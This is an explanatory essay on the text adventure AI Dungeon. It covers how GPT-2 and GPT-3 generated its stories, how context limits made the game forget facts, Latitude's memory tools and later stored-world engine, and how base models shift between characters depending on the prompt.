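# AI Dungeon and what it showed about language models

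## How a language model can run a text adventure

AI Dungeon is a text adventure game in which a language model writes the story in reply to whatever the player types. A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of text, given the text so far. Nick Walton, then a student at Brigham Young University in Utah, put the first version online in 2019, and later founded the company Latitude with his brother Alan to run the game. The game used models from the AI company OpenAI, first GPT-2 and then, from the middle of 2020, GPT-3. By August of that year it had more than a million monthly players, according to Walton's figures in Publishers Weekly's *AI Storytelling Game May Expand Publishing's Horizons* (2020). Many of them had never spent hours with a language model before. The model had no fixed character, and could narrate a dungeon crawl, speak as a wizard or give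 an interview as Mahatma Gandhi, depending on the text it was continuing.

### Games with a parser and games without

In a classic text adventure such as Zork, which programmers at MIT wrote in the late 1970s, the player types short commands, and a parser matches them against verbs and nouns that the author has prepared. The program also stores the game's world as a set of records of where the player is, what each room contains and which doors are locked. If the player types "unlock chest", the parser picks out the verb and the object. The program then checks that the chest is in the room and that the player holds a key, changes the chest's record from locked to open, and prints a sentence that the author wrote for that action. The program rejects any command outside the prepared list, so players spent a lot of time guessing the right words. PC Gamer's *This AI writes a text adventure while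 you play it* likens this to reading the designer's mind.

AI Dungeon had no parser, and its 2019 and 2020 versions had no stored world either. A person wrote the opening lines, and after that every sentence came from the model or the player. *2019*, a history of the game from 50 Years of Text Games, describes the engine as a black box that takes in words, puts out words and keeps track of nothing. A key existed only while the text the model was working from mentioned or implied one, and a player without a key could still open the chest by typing that he opened it. One of the first players, commenting under the release announcement from AI Dungeon (2019), reported starting as a peasant in a fantasy kingdom and immediately shooting at the soldiers with a .45. A parser game would have rejected the command because no author had given the peasant a pistol, but in AI Dungeon the pistol existed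 because the player had mentioned it.

This freedom left the developers with less control. *50 Years of Text Games* points out that a programmer can easily add an inventory to a parser game, but nobody could add one directly to GPT-2. Latitude could change only the text that went into the model and how the game handled the text that came out.

### Predicting the next token

GPT-2 and GPT-3 work on tokens, units of text that are words or parts of words. Call the tokens of the story so far x_1, x_2 and so on up to x_(t-1). For every token in its vocabulary, the model computes the probability that this token comes next:

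p(x_t | x_1 ... x_(t-1))

The vertical bar means "given". GPT-2's vocabulary contains 50,257 tokens, according to *How to Do Things with Deep Learning Code*, Hua and Raley's (2023) close reading of the model's code and the game's. Each step therefore yields 50,257 probabilities that add up to one. The program draws a token from this distribution, adds it to the end of the story and runs the computation again on the longer text. A paragraph of narration takes dozens of these steps.

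In training, OpenAI adjusted the model's parameters, the numbers inside it that determine these probabilities, so that the tokens that came next in a huge body of human writing received higher probabilities. This was the only aim of the training. In *Creating the ever-improvising text adventures of AI Dungeon 2*, an interview with Harris (2020), Walton said this is enough to run a game because a model that learns to predict the likely next word also learns which events are likely to come next, so a character who gets stabbed might die. That seems right, though the events are likely by the standards of written text, where peasants with pistols are unusual but possible.

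Drawing a token from the distribution is called sampling, and a setting called temperature controls how likely the program is to draw less probable tokens. At temperature T the program raises each probability p to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. If the model gives "sword" 70%, "bow" 20% and "breath" 10% after "You draw your", these become about 91%, 7% and 2% at a temperature of 0.5, and 52%, 28% and 20% at a temperature of 2. Low temperatures give safe prose but also encourage loops, and Walton told Harris that repetition was a big problem with GPT-2 at low settings. A player who typed "find love" in the first days of the December 2019 version got "You find a woman" twelve times in a row. Each repetition becomes part of the text that the model uses for its next prediction, which makes another repetition more probable. According to *Here Be Dragons*, an article from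 the online-teaching company DeepLearning.AI, Walton addressed this by penalizing words that the model had already used.

The model continues a text called the prompt, whose maximum length is the context window. That limit was 1,024 tokens for GPT-2 and 2,048 for GPT-3, roughly 750 and 1,500 English words. If a player names her horse in the opening scene and the story runs on for twenty pages, the name drops out of the window and the model will generate a new one. The game often sent less text than the window allowed. Walton, posting on Twitter as nickwalton00 (2020), said the GPT-3 version sent about the last thousand tokens. For the GPT-2 version, 50 Years of Text Games gives the last eight exchanges between player and model, while *Here Be Dragons* gives the last ten prompts and the original setting. Walton changed the program often enough that both may be correct. The tools he added for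 pinning facts to a story put chosen sentences back into the prompt without changing the model.

Fine-tuning is one way to make a general model produce a particular kind of text. It trains the model further on a smaller, chosen body of writing, which changes the model's parameters. Walton fine-tuned GPT-2 on about 30 megabytes of stories from ChooseYourStory.com, a site where amateurs publish branching fiction. The notes to AI Dungeon's public code show that he formatted the text as the start of a story followed by alternating actions and results. An invented example is "You stand before a gate", "You pick the lock", "The gate swings open".

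A few-shot prompt shows the model some worked examples and then an unfinished one, without changing the model's parameters. After "cheese: fromage; bread: pain; apple:", for example, the probable continuation is "pomme". OpenAI (2020) described its GPT-3 service as a system that completes a text by attempting to match the pattern in it.

A running adventure affects the model in much the same way, since every finished turn is another example of what a turn looks like. AI Dungeon's current guidebook warns players about one effect of this. The game rewrites actions and speech to begin with "You", so players who enter nothing else will get more and more narration that begins with "You", because that is the most common pattern in the prompt.

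### One turn of the game

A wrapper sits between the player and the model. It is ordinary software that edits the prompt, chooses the model and trims the output. The player starts a turn by choosing one of three input modes, Do, Say or Story. In Do mode, the wrapper turns the typed words into a second-person sentence. In the guidebook's example, the player types "Enter the throne room to tell the king of my discovery" and the model receives "You enter the throne room to tell the king of your discovery", with an angle bracket in front to mark the line as the player's. In Say mode, the wrapper puts the words in quotation marks after "You say", according to AI Dungeon's *The Say Mode*. In Story mode, it changes nothing, and the game treats the player's sentence exactly as it treats the model's own output, according to AI Dungeon's page on that mode. The December 2019 version had a single text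 field instead of buttons for these modes. According to its help text, players were supposed to start an action with a verb and put speech in quotation marks.

The wrapper then joins the new line to the recent story. Hua and Raley traced this step in the public code to a component named StoryManager, which strings together the past actions and the model's past replies. The model receives the result as one continuous piece of prose and extends it token by token. The wrapper then removes any unfinished sentence and the end-of-text marker from the model's output, corrects some punctuation and, unless the player has switched this off, masks any word on a list of 114 profanities. Hua and Raley write that the wrapper also converts the model's output into the second person, whereas Walton told Harris that it converted the player's input. The guidebook's examples support Walton's account of the input,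 and the program may well have done both.

The player can then accept the passage by typing the next action, edit it, undo it, or re-roll, which means discarding the continuation and drawing another from the same prompt. A transcript in 50 Years of Text Games shows how much a re-roll can change the story. The player, a wizard reading a strange book, used Story to write that his mind had begun "vibrating with some strange, alien frequency". In the model's continuation, he felt weak and tired. The player re-rolled, and in the new continuation he felt stronger and more energetic than ever before. The program had no stored record of how the wizard felt, and the prompt made both continuations fairly probable. Once the player had kept the second, the first had no influence on anything that followed.

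The model bases every later prediction on the text that remains, whoever wrote it. The angle bracket marks Do and Say lines, but nothing marks Story lines or narration that the player has rewritten. A player can also stop mid-sentence. After "Then, the wise old man says to you," (the guidebook's example), the most probable continuation is speech from the old man.

### From the hackathon to GPT-3

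Walton had the idea at a hackathon in March 2019. OpenAI had announced GPT-2 the month before but had released only the smallest of its four sizes. That model had 117 million parameters by OpenAI's first count and 124 million by a later one. OpenAI held back the largest, with 1.5 billion, over fears of misuse. It had trained all four on the same 40 gigabytes of text, from about eight million web pages that Reddit users had linked to.

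In the hackathon version, the player picked from a list of actions and could not type freely. According to Boing Boing's *AI Dungeon offers infinite, baffling adventures created with GPT-2* (2019), Walton wrote the first couple of sentences and the verbs for the actions, and the model wrote the rest, including the choices. On each turn, the model received the opening, the last block of story and the last action. The samples in *50 Years of Text Games* show a menu of four options beginning "You attack", "You use", "You tell" and "You go", which the model completed with text such as "You attack me with a slice of bread; you don't get a chance."

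This version was first released to the public in 2019, probably in April. 50 Years of Text Games gives the date as 15 April and quotes what Walton wrote when he put the game online. Walton told Harris the following January that the release was in May, but he was recalling it in passing. A couple of thousand people tried this version.

OpenAI released the full 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 in November 2019. Walton fine-tuned it, replaced the menu with the open text field, and published the result as AI Dungeon 2 on 5 December. The game drew 100,000 players within a week.

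GPT-3 followed in May 2020 with 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI's paper on the model gives its training data as 300 billion tokens, from filtered web pages, two collections of books and the English Wikipedia. Popular accounts often overstate this amount. 50 Years of Text Games, for example, gives over a trillion words, a figure that probably comes from the raw web archive before OpenAI filtered it.

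OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 through an online service rather than publishing the model for download. Other companies' software sent the service a prompt and received a continuation. When the service opened on 11 June 2020, *Buzzy research lab OpenAI debuts first product* (Vanian, 2020) listed Latitude among the organisations already testing it.

Latitude called its GPT-3 model Dragon and offered it only to paying players. 50 Years of Text Games dates Dragon to June, but Mind Matters (2020) wrote in July that Walton had "just announced" it. Walton's announcement, AI Dungeon's *Dragon Model Upgrade*, largely resolves the conflict, because it mentions that Latitude had spent several weeks working with OpenAI and comparing the models in trials with players. So some players were probably reading GPT-3's prose in June, before Latitude put Dragon on sale in July. Other players got Griffin, a smaller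 GPT-3 model, although Mitchell, in *Repetition and Defamiliarization in AI Dungeon and Project December*, identifies Griffin as GPT-2. In April 2021 Latitude introduced a filter against sexual content involving children, and a long quarrel with its players began.

### Base models under a light coat

All the models in this history were close to base models, which are trained only to continue text and not to behave as an assistant. Latitude's fine-tuning did not change that. Walton's 30 megabytes of stories came to less than a thousandth of the text on which OpenAI had trained GPT-2, and they taught the model a format in which a second-person action leads to a result. The model could still produce other kinds of text it had learned from the web. In December 2019, one player started a custom adventure in which the hero was the game itself, and typed that it should buy processing power through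 Amazon Web Services. The next passage left the story and explained, in the style of an encyclopedia, that Amazon Web Services is a cloud computing service, because the name in the prompt had made an encyclopedia entry a probable continuation.

An assistant such as ChatGPT starts out as a base model too, but its developers then train it on examples of good answers and on people's ratings of its replies, until it responds as the same helpful character to nearly all prompts. OpenAI had taken a step in this direction by November 2021, when it listed "Instruct" models, which were trained to follow instructions, among the year's improvements to its service (OpenAI, 2021). Dragon and Griffin came earlier and had no such consistent character. If a player asked where the amulet was, the answer depended on who was in the scene. The model might tell the truth when writing as a priest or lie when writing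 as a thief, and if the scene so far read like a quiz, it might produce another question instead of an answer.

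## The GPT-2 version of December 2019

AI Dungeon 2 replaced the menu with a text field, which players noticed at once. The text field depended on two changes they could not see. The game now used the full GPT-2, which was about twelve times the size of the model in the hackathon game, and Walton had fine-tuned it on interactive stories.

In a post quoted in mxdwn's *AI Dungeon 2 is an “Infinite” Text-Based Adventure Game*, Walton explained that computational cost had restricted the first version to a menu of choices that the game generated. The model had written these actions in advance, and the server had stored them. This was practical because four options a turn lead to only 1,024 different stories after five turns, and everyone who picks the same options can get the same text. With a text field, players can type anything, so the model has to run again for every turn of every game. It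 also has to continue sentences that it did not write, and the small GPT-2 had often become incoherent even when continuing its own text. Fine-tuning helped because it had taught the model to follow an action with a result.

### The code around the model

Hua and Raley wrote about AI Dungeon as a case of "citizen NLP", meaning research on natural language processing by people outside the laboratories. In a later study of the game's public code, they separate the code that computes GPT-2's predictions from the code around it, which any developer can replace without affecting the predictions.

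OpenAI had published GPT-2 with two small programs for trying it out. One of them takes a prompt, prints a continuation and then takes another prompt, keeping nothing from the first. If someone typed "You enter the cave" and then "You light a torch", the second continuation would mention the cave only by chance. AI Dungeon's public code contains a nearly exact copy of GPT-2 but replaces these two programs with play.py, a loop that takes the player's line, runs the model and prints the result. The loop relies on a component called StoryManager for the earlier turns, so any continuity in an adventure came from a list of past sentences kept by a Python program.

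The same loop handled a few commands. If the player typed "revert", the program moved back one place in that list and stopped sending the last exchange to the model. "Alter" let the player rewrite the model's latest passage, and "remember" stored a sentence that the program added to every later prompt. All of this took fewer than a hundred lines of simple if-statements, and Hua and Raley emphasize how little a programmer needed to know about neural networks to write them.

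Hua and Raley also regard the commands as examples of true collaboration between players and the model, which seems generous. An "alter" does not change the model's parameters, and a player who corrects a mistake in one story may well see it again in the next. The commands gave players control over the prompt. Hua and Raley's larger argument is stronger. GPT-2 only generates text, and it takes other code to turn it into a dungeon master, a chatbot or (in the other program they studied) a dictionary of words that do not exist. Some of what players experienced as a dungeon master therefore came from formatting.

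### The download bill

Players played the game through Google Colab, a service that runs programs on Google's computers. Google provided the processors for free, but the five-gigabyte model had to be copied to them from the project's storage at the start of every session. Each copy cost Walton's laboratory at Brigham Young University 30 to 40 cents.

According to 50 Years of Text Games, the bill reached $50,000 in three days. At 30 to 40 cents a download, that is about 125,000 to 167,000 downloads. The number of downloads could exceed the first week's 100,000 players because each new session required a new download, and players went through more than 500,000 adventures that week. If only 60,000 people had played by the third day, two or three sessions each would account for the whole sum.

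Other accounts give lower figures. A commenter in *AI Dungeon 2*, a thread from that month on the forum Tildes, cited a tweet in which Walton put the cost at $10,000 a day. For comparison, the commenter calculated from Wikipedia's accounts that it spent about $6,417 a day on hosting. A month later Walton told Harris that the charges had come to over $20,000 within a few days. Both of Walton's figures probably date from before the bill had finished rising. His fullest account, quoted in 50 Years of Text Games, says the laboratory was calm at $7,000, nervous at $15,000, agreed at $20,000 that something had to be done, and ready to shut things down at $30,000. The tweet dates from the middle of the crisis, and "over $20,000" is compatible with $50,000, though somewhat understated.

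Walton took the game offline. Within days, fans had helped him move the model to a torrent, a way of sharing large files directly between users' computers. The model ran very slowly on home computers without a powerful graphics processor. Mobile apps followed on 17 December, with the model on rented servers, and Walton set up a page on the crowdfunding site Patreon to help pay for them, Publishers Weekly reported. There was no longer a charge for moving the model, but the new company now had to pay for the computing time used by every turn. By February 2020 the game had more than a million players.

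### Ready improvisation

The game accepted almost any action. Janelle Shane, who writes about AI, ate the moon in one story. Walton started a band with a group of skeletons, and in another story he brought a tree to life and became its best friend. One reviewer compared the game to a book being written, while the reader waited, by "a room full of unhinged authors hopped up on sherbet and gin". Another compared it to student improvisation with a terrible partner, and a third to dreams. 50 Years of Text Games, which collects these verdicts, adds that most reviewers ended up printing their transcripts, since no two players had the same text to review.

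The comparison with dreams fits the transcripts well. Each sentence follows reasonably from the one before, but the plot drifts. In one transcript, a wizard who has travelled to a ruin to find a spellbook learns that a fire has destroyed it, and he searches for another. The next passage jumps to the following day, when he finds a small book that looks almost exactly like the lost one but is "much older than the last one", although he never saw the last one intact.

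Players soon noticed how hard it was to fail. *Here Be Dragons* describes a game in which roadside bandits handed over their sword because the player's squire asked for it. A player in the Tildes thread wrote that GPT-2 treated everything in its prompt as fact, which made Jedi mind tricks nearly unstoppable. Another passed on a suggestion from the game's Reddit forum to put "attempt to" before an action. The player who recommended it had attempted to steal a horse in the game, failed, and been kicked in the groin.

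The remedy works because "You steal the horse" reports a success, and a continuation that left the horse in its stable would contradict the text the model was given. "You attempt to steal the horse" leaves the result open, and writers often use "attempt" for things that go wrong. The wizard in the ruin similarly fell straight down when his player typed "see if I can fly", then tried again and flew.

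Someone in the same thread suggested training the model on stories in which the player fails. Latitude eventually did something similar with Wayfarer Small 2, which its *AI Models and their Differences* describes as fine-tuned for combat, injury and harsh consequences. Players can ask for a gentler story in the prompt, but Latitude warns that this does not always work, because the model was trained entirely for harsher ones.

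### How a story loses a fact

The other common complaint was that the game forgot things. Harris found that it occasionally lost track of a situation over several turns. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern wrote in *Choose-Your-Own-Adventure AI Dungeon Games* that the best sessions felt like the simulation of an entire world, but that the average one fell well short, partly because such models had no memory and could not plan.

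Suppose, for example, that the wrapper sends the model the opening setting, a river town in winter, along with the last eight exchanges and the player's new line. In the first exchange the player hires a ferryman, and the model names him Bram and writes that he lost his left hand to frostbite. The next few turns are about the crossing and a quarrel with a toll collector, who calls Bram by name in the sixth exchange, but nobody mentions the hand again.

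On turn nine the prompt still contains exchanges one to eight. If the player asked Bram to row now, the model might well have him steady one oar with his forearm, because the sentence about frostbite makes that continuation more probable. On turn ten, the wrapper drops the first exchange to make room for the ninth. Bram's name is still in the prompt because of the toll collector, but the sentence about frostbite is not. The player asks Bram to help with a heavy chest. In most stories people lift heavy chests with both hands, so the model writes that Bram does too.

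That sentence becomes part of the prompt for turn eleven and makes further mentions of two hands more likely. The ferryman's name can be lost too. If nobody uses it after turn ten, it drops out of the prompt on turn nineteen, and a player who then asks the ferryman his name will probably get a new answer. The player can still scroll up to the first exchange and read about the frostbite, but the model's prompt no longer includes that exchange.

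The model can also contradict a fact that is still in the window. The sentence about frostbite only makes two-handed lifting less likely, so the model will sometimes write it anyway. A better model makes this kind of mistake less often, but a longer window does not help.

An essay on context windows from The Long Context compares a model's parameters to long-term memory and its window to short-term memory. In these terms, Gandhi is in GPT-2's long-term memory, because the training data contained a lot of writing about him, while Bram is only in its short-term memory. The upgrade to GPT-3 enlarged the parameters far more than the window, so it expanded the information the model could draw on about Gandhi much more than the number of pages over which it could keep track of Bram.

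Losing track of a character in the story is a different fault from having no character of one's own, although a player may find it hard to tell them apart during a game. If the wrapper puts the frostbite back into every prompt, Bram will mostly stay one-handed, but the model will still have no views of its own about him. If the player moves the scene to a courtroom, it will write the judge just as readily, and if she changes one line so that Bram has been planning to rob her since the crossing, it will continue with a robber. A novelist with amnesia might forget Bram's hand, but she would still have her own tastes and opinion of robbery. A perfect record of the story would have given GPT-2 better information about Bram and the judge, but no tastes or opinions of its own.

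Wayfarer's harshness, which no memory tool could have produced, is a small step towards a character because it comes from training and can persist when the prompt asks for kindness.

### Putting facts back into the prompt

Latitude's first fixes changed the prompt. The "remember" command became a button for pinning facts, and the recent story included in the prompt grew to the last eight exchanges. The interface placed the pinned facts at the start of the prompt and a separate Author's Note a few sentences before the end. Pinning a fact only changed the probabilities of what the model would write, and Latitude told players that the model would not always use pinned facts or repeat them correctly.

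Pinned facts take up room in every prompt, even when they are irrelevant to the scene. World notes, which Latitude called World Info and later Story Cards, were meant to solve this. The player writes a note about Bram and gives it a key, usually a word or two. According to Latitude, the interface adds the note to the prompt when the key appears in the last few actions. But in the ferry story, if the key is "Bram" and recent actions call him only "the ferryman", the interface leaves the note out, and the model may describe his missing hand as if it were still there.

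In the autumn of 2020 Latitude also began to check the model's output. It trained a second model to detect sentences in which the player achieves a goal, such as "at last, you have claimed the sword!", and used it to track quests. The game could then record which goals the player had achieved, though the record was wrong whenever the second model misclassified a sentence.

The game now has more tools, which share the same context. Instructions, pinned facts, the story summary and the player's last action can together fill up to 70% of it. If they exceed that, according to Latitude, the program shortens or drops the less important ones, which can include pinned facts. Latitude's *New Player Guide* describes pinned facts as always in context, which is true only if the player keeps this material short. With a window of 2,000 tokens, a player who uses the full 70% leaves about 600 tokens, or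 450 words, for the recent story, the world notes and everything else.

The Memory Bank, a newer tool, is meant to fit more of the story into the remaining space by condensing stretches of it into short summaries and putting the most relevant ones into the prompt. According to Latitude's *What is the Memory System?*, it selects them partly with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts, with similar numbers for passages on similar subjects. The program can then find an old summary about the ferry when the player returns to the river. The detail about Bram's hand is kept only if the summary included it.

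Context windows have grown since 2019, but how much depends on the player's subscription. Players on the most expensive subscriptions can have 128,000 tokens with some models. Free players get 2,000 to 4,000, so some of them have no more context in 2026 than GPT-3 offered in 2020. Latitude still publishes a guide, *How do I manage my Context?*, for people whose stories become incoherent or lose important details, and advises users of one of its larger models to keep their notes up to date if they want the model to keep track of events.

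### Voyage and the return of the stored world

In the game's first weeks, a player on Tildes had proposed a more thorough fix, which would need a coherent model of the world, with persistent characters, places and items, and a way to combine it with what the player called a "babble-bot". Latitude has since built a separate game along these lines. It began as a project called Heroes, which the company renamed Voyage in October 2025 and opened to everyone in August 2026.

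Voyage runs on what Latitude calls the World Engine. In its April 2026 announcement, Latitude described the engine as deterministic, meaning that the same action in the same situation always has the same result. It tracks health, inventory, currency, geography and relationships outside the language model, over thousands of turns. The company went through six prototype engines in five years to develop it.

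This restores the part of Zork that AI Dungeon lacked. When the peasant tries to draw a .45, a program with a stored inventory can check for the pistol, find none and refuse the action before the model writes anything. It can still do this on turn two thousand, because the record does not depend on what is in the prompt. This solves the problem for this kind of fact, which neither pinned notes nor a longer context window could have done.

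Latitude goes further and promises that the model cannot "hallucinate" such facts away. GamesBeat describes the engine in almost the same words, so its article doesn't independently confirm this. The promise is believable for the records themselves but less certain for the prose, since a model can be given a record of three coins and still write that the player pays with five. The program would have to compare each passage with its records and correct it. The records can also hold only the kinds of facts their designers provided for, so a health score will not show that Bram has lost a hand unless the system also keeps notes on injuries.

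The model also writes the characters still. GamesBeat reports that quests form as part of the story and are unscripted. A stored relationship may establish that Bram distrusts the player, but the model has to generate the dialogue that shows it, along with anything else he cares about. A journalist who tried Voyage in the spring of 2026 met a threatening troll who began to talk about his marital problems. The engine may have stored the troll's health, but the model presumably generated the marital problems.

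## Any character on request: the GPT-3 version of 2020

With Dragon, Latitude's paid GPT-3 model, the characters in the game became more consistent. In the GPT-2 story of the wizard and the burnt spellbook, a near copy of the book had simply turned up the next day. 50 Years of Text Games also prints a Dragon passage about the same book, in which the player knocks at a locked door and tells the voice behind it what he is looking for. The voice asks suspiciously why he wants it. When he claims to be a humble seeker of knowledge, the voice explains that it guards the library and that he must first win a game of chess. The guard keeps the same job and the same condition for entry from one turn to the next.

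This may be a flattering sample. In *AI Dungeon*, his post announcing Dragon, Walton described a long game about the same book and conceded that his excerpt "may be slightly cherry picked", though he said its coherence was normal for the model. Janelle Shane made a fairer comparison by repeating an old test. She played as a goose in December 2019 and again in July 2020, and told Publishers Weekly that the game was now much better at remembering her wings and beak. She also said it had a much larger memory. But Latitude sent Dragon only about a thousand tokens of story, roughly GPT-2's limit, so the improvement probably came largely from better use of the same amount of text.

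Gizmodo gave the older model and Dragon the same opening, in which a crime scene investigator arrives in a suburb where a woman has found a skull in her garbage can. With the older model, he photographs the skull, asks the woman to step back behind the tape, and then pulls up in a car at a house with a "For Sale" sign, although he never left the scene. With Dragon, he notices a metal box in the grass containing three playing cards with skulls on them. The first card shows the woman from the garbage can. When the player looks at the second, the investigator recognises a young man in police uniform as "the same man on the first card".

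That contradiction came only a few lines after the description of the first card, so the description was almost certainly still in the prompt. Dragon was better at inventing details that fit the scene than at keeping them consistent. The comparison with the older model is less certain, because free players had Griffin by the end of July and Gizmodo's "older" passages may have come from it rather than GPT-2.

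### A cheap way to try GPT-3

Most people who wanted to try GPT-3 in the summer of 2020 could not get direct access. Short (2020) wrote in *Mid-August Link Assortment* that a limited group had had access for a couple of months. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, two critics of claims made for language models, complained in *GPT-3, Bloviator* (2020) that OpenAI had put them off indefinitely while giving the media access. Dragon, the GPT-3 version of AI Dungeon, cost $10 a month after a free first week.

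The game's genre menu included a "custom" option, which asked players to describe their character and the start of the story in a few sentences. The suggested example was about a knight hunting a dragon, but the game accepted any text and passed it to the model as the prompt. Adweek used the option to co-write an article about AI Dungeon, with an opening in which the player was an Adweek reporter and the game had just moved to GPT-3. Publishers Weekly similarly had the model write answers for the program's creator, including the line "The only problem is that it makes little sense" about the program's stories. The real creator, Walton, told the magazine that GPT-3 had brought a huge increase in quality.

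Other players dropped the story almost entirely. A reader's letter in Marginal Revolution's *GPT-3, etc* (2020) described a player who said he had got Dragon to write code, tutor him in pharmacology and translate between English, French and Chinese. He also posted a hymn to the Moon Goddess about Amazon's warehouses, which the model wrote in the voice of an oracle. The reader took these results as a preliminary sign of general intelligence. They support the more modest conclusion that a suitable opening could still bring out most of GPT-3's other abilities after Latitude had fine-tuned it on adventures.

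The game was still a poor way to measure those abilities. Walton, posting as nickwalton00, warned on 2 August that Latitude had fine-tuned the model and chosen settings to suit its stories, and that GPT-2 wrote the first reply to any custom opening. A commenter on *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* added that outsiders did not know what the game did to their text, and that some players had reported results for "GPT-3" without selecting Dragon.

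### What the prompt fixed and what the model supplied

50 Years of Text Games, describing the GPT-2 period, mentions an interview with Mahatma Gandhi as an example of what players could ask for. It prints no transcript, but the prompt would have set the name and the interview format, and the model would have supplied a manner of speaking and perhaps some facts about Gandhi's life. OpenAI had noted that GPT-2 did best on subjects that appeared often in its training data, such as Brexit and Miley Cyrus. By the same reasoning, the model would invent much more of an interview with an obscure Victorian botanist, although the botanist might sound just as confident.

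The best-documented interviews are with the physicist Stephen Hawking, whom players chose to test GPT-3's reasoning. One opening described him as a very smart man who answers clearly and correctly, "even though sometimes your questions are silly". The player asked what happens if you drop an anvil on your foot. Hawking complained that this was a silly question and a trick, and answered that the foot would be crushed. The prompt had set his name and intelligence, and its mention of silly questions had made him irritable, but the answer about the foot came from the model.

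Another player asked Hawking about a bullet fired straight up, with no air resistance, in a world where gravity switches off for good after a set time. Hawking said the bullet would never come back if gravity lasted three seconds, and he gave the same answer when the time was changed to five minutes. After the player told him this was wrong and restated the problem, Hawking said the bullet would fall back down. The player then asked how long gravity would have to last for that to happen, and he said about two minutes.

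That is a good answer. Gravity takes 9.8 metres per second off the bullet's speed every second, or 1,176 metres per second over two minutes, which is about the muzzle velocity of the fastest rifles. A bullet still rising when gravity stops will rise forever, and one already falling will come down. But when the player tried three minutes, Hawking said the bullet would never come back. No physicist could hold both views. The prompt had specified a physicist, and the model produced physics that was right in places but inconsistent with what it had written two lines earlier.

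Players also set up therapy sessions, in which the model could play either role. Some AI Dungeon players made it the patient, while other people testing GPT-3 that summer used it as the therapist. A patient in a therapy scene usually has troubles to discuss, so a model given that role is likely to write about troubles whether or not anything in it corresponds to them. If the player swaps the roles, the model writes sympathetic questions about the player's troubles instead. These transcripts are therefore very weak evidence about the model's own condition.

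Emily Bellavia used Dragon to write a longer work, the fantasy novel *Lady Emilia Stormbringer*. According to Publishers Weekly, she passed the story back and forth with the game, and her title page credits the book as directed by her and written by "Dragon". Her introduction says the AI learns to adapt to the writer's style as the story goes on. This is true of the text but misleading about the model, which only had her recent pages in its prompt and would have lost the style after a few pages of recipes. Each passage she kept further constrained what the model wrote next, so "directed" is a fair description of her part.

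### Three meanings of "no fixed persona"

People who say that such a model has no fixed persona may mean that its character changes from one story to the next, that it can change in the middle of a story, or that there is no underlying speaker whose knowledge and opinions stay the same across characters. The transcripts support these claims to very different degrees.

The model could clearly change character between stories. It wrote Hawking, a library guard and a pharmacology tutor, and players needed only a new opening to switch between them. Any novelist can do the same, so this is the least surprising claim.

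*GPT-3 space opera* (Sotala, 2020) is a useful transcript for studying changes within a story because Sotala explains how it was edited. Sotala wrote an opening about a starfleet prince who wakes to alarms after a long sleep, and then played only the prince, sometimes cutting the end of a passage or asking for more. The model wrote a marine captain, who grins and shrugs, and a ship's computer, which says "One moment" and reads out crew numbers. It also wrote two of the prince's questions to the captain, although the prince was Sotala's character, because it continued the player's part like any other.

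A scene with several speakers is ordinary fiction, however, and each of them stayed in character. The Hawking interviews contain a clearer change. When the player asked what would happen to cats without friction, one of the model's continuations had the reply come from someone called Cecilia, who is not introduced in the published excerpts. She remarked that this was all getting a bit silly. The player then put the next question to her, and she answered it. A change can also be more gradual. *The “AI Dungeons” Dragon Model is heavily path dependent*, a post about testing the model on ethics, reports that how sensibly the model discussed a moral problem depended heavily on the conversation leading up to it.

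The claim that there is no stable speaker is harder to establish from transcripts. In the interview with the irritable Hawking, the player asked how many cookies there are on three plates with one cookie each, and Hawking answered eight. The model then wrote a line in which the player objected that the number was three, and Hawking agreed. A single speaker who believed the answer was eight would not have written the correction, but one writing a comic scene might have. The exchange shows that a character's mistake is not necessarily the limit of what the model can produce, but it is equally consistent with a hidden author and with no author.

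Asking the model about itself does not help. One player told an AI character that it was a neural network and asked why it was worse at square roots than a calculator. It replied that its designers had built it only to recognise images. When the player objected, it said its training data had consisted of romance novels. Both statements are false, and they contradict each other. This "AI" was a character like Hawking, put together from what people write about AI, and its answers were no more informative about the model than his.

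An opinion or a gap in knowledge that appeared in every character, whatever the prompt, would be evidence of a stable speaker. The transcripts from 2020 show neither, but nobody had searched for them systematically. GPT-3's training objective is a better argument against such a speaker than any transcript. OpenAI trained the model to predict the writing of a vast number of people who disagreed with one another, and keeping to a single set of opinions would have made those predictions worse.

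### A weighted mixture of characters

One way to make sense of these cases is to treat the model's output as a mixture. The prompt makes some characters more probable than others, and each character makes some continuations more probable than others. In symbols, with c standing for a character:

p(text | prompt) = sum over c of p(c | prompt) × p(text | c, prompt)

The first factor on the right is the weight of a character given the prompt. The second is the probability that this character would produce the text. Every new line joins the prompt and shifts weight toward the characters who would probably have said it.

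Suppose that an opening about Hawking leaves two possibilities, a careful physicist and a comedian's version of him, each with a weight of 0.5. The player asks why the bullet falls, and the reply is "Because… gravity… duh", a line the model actually wrote. Suppose also that the comic Hawking would say this with a probability of 0.04 and the careful one with a probability of 0.01. Multiplying each probability by 0.5 gives 0.02 and 0.005, and dividing each result by their sum, 0.025, gives new weights of 0.8 for the comic Hawking and 0.2 for the careful one.

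The new weights affect the next answer. If the careful Hawking is right 90% of the time and the comic one 40%, the chance of a correct answer was 65% before the joke and is 50% after it. A second joke with the same ratio would raise the comic's weight to about 0.94. The same updating would explain why the player with the bullet found it necessary to ask Hawking other physics questions first, since each competent answer that stayed in the prompt was more evidence that the speaker was competent. It may also explain Cecilia, whose weight was tiny until one draw happened to produce her name and made it part of the text that later draws depended on.

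The mixture is an interpretation; nobody had found a list of characters with weights inside Dragon. The formula is too flexible to test alone, because any set of probabilities can be written this way with a free choice of characters. It becomes informative only when the characters are recognisable and few. Hawking's three-minute answer is hard to explain as a mixture, since neither a careful physicist nor a comedian has an obvious reason to contradict himself there. The simplest explanation is that the model imitated the physicist imperfectly, which a mixture of well-defined characters leaves out unless the formula's second factor allows for errors.

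### Bad prompts and discarded answers

If the prompt determines which speaker GPT-3 imitates, a stupid answer may mean only that it is imitating a stupid speaker. Gwern (2020) therefore proposed, as a rule for testing GPT-3, that sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not its absence. He compared this to an intelligence test, which a child can easily fail on purpose but can hardly pass by accident. If someone asks how many eyes a horse has and the model starts a knock-knock joke, Gwern advises working out what kind of text the question resembled and rewriting the question. When he asked for a summary of Harry Potter in the style of Hemingway, GPT-3 could return a dozen foul-mouthed reviews of twentieth-century literature. He solved the problem by writing the first few sentences of a parody himself. He also noted that people had used dialogue to get GPT-3 to solve some sums that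 it failed in a single step.

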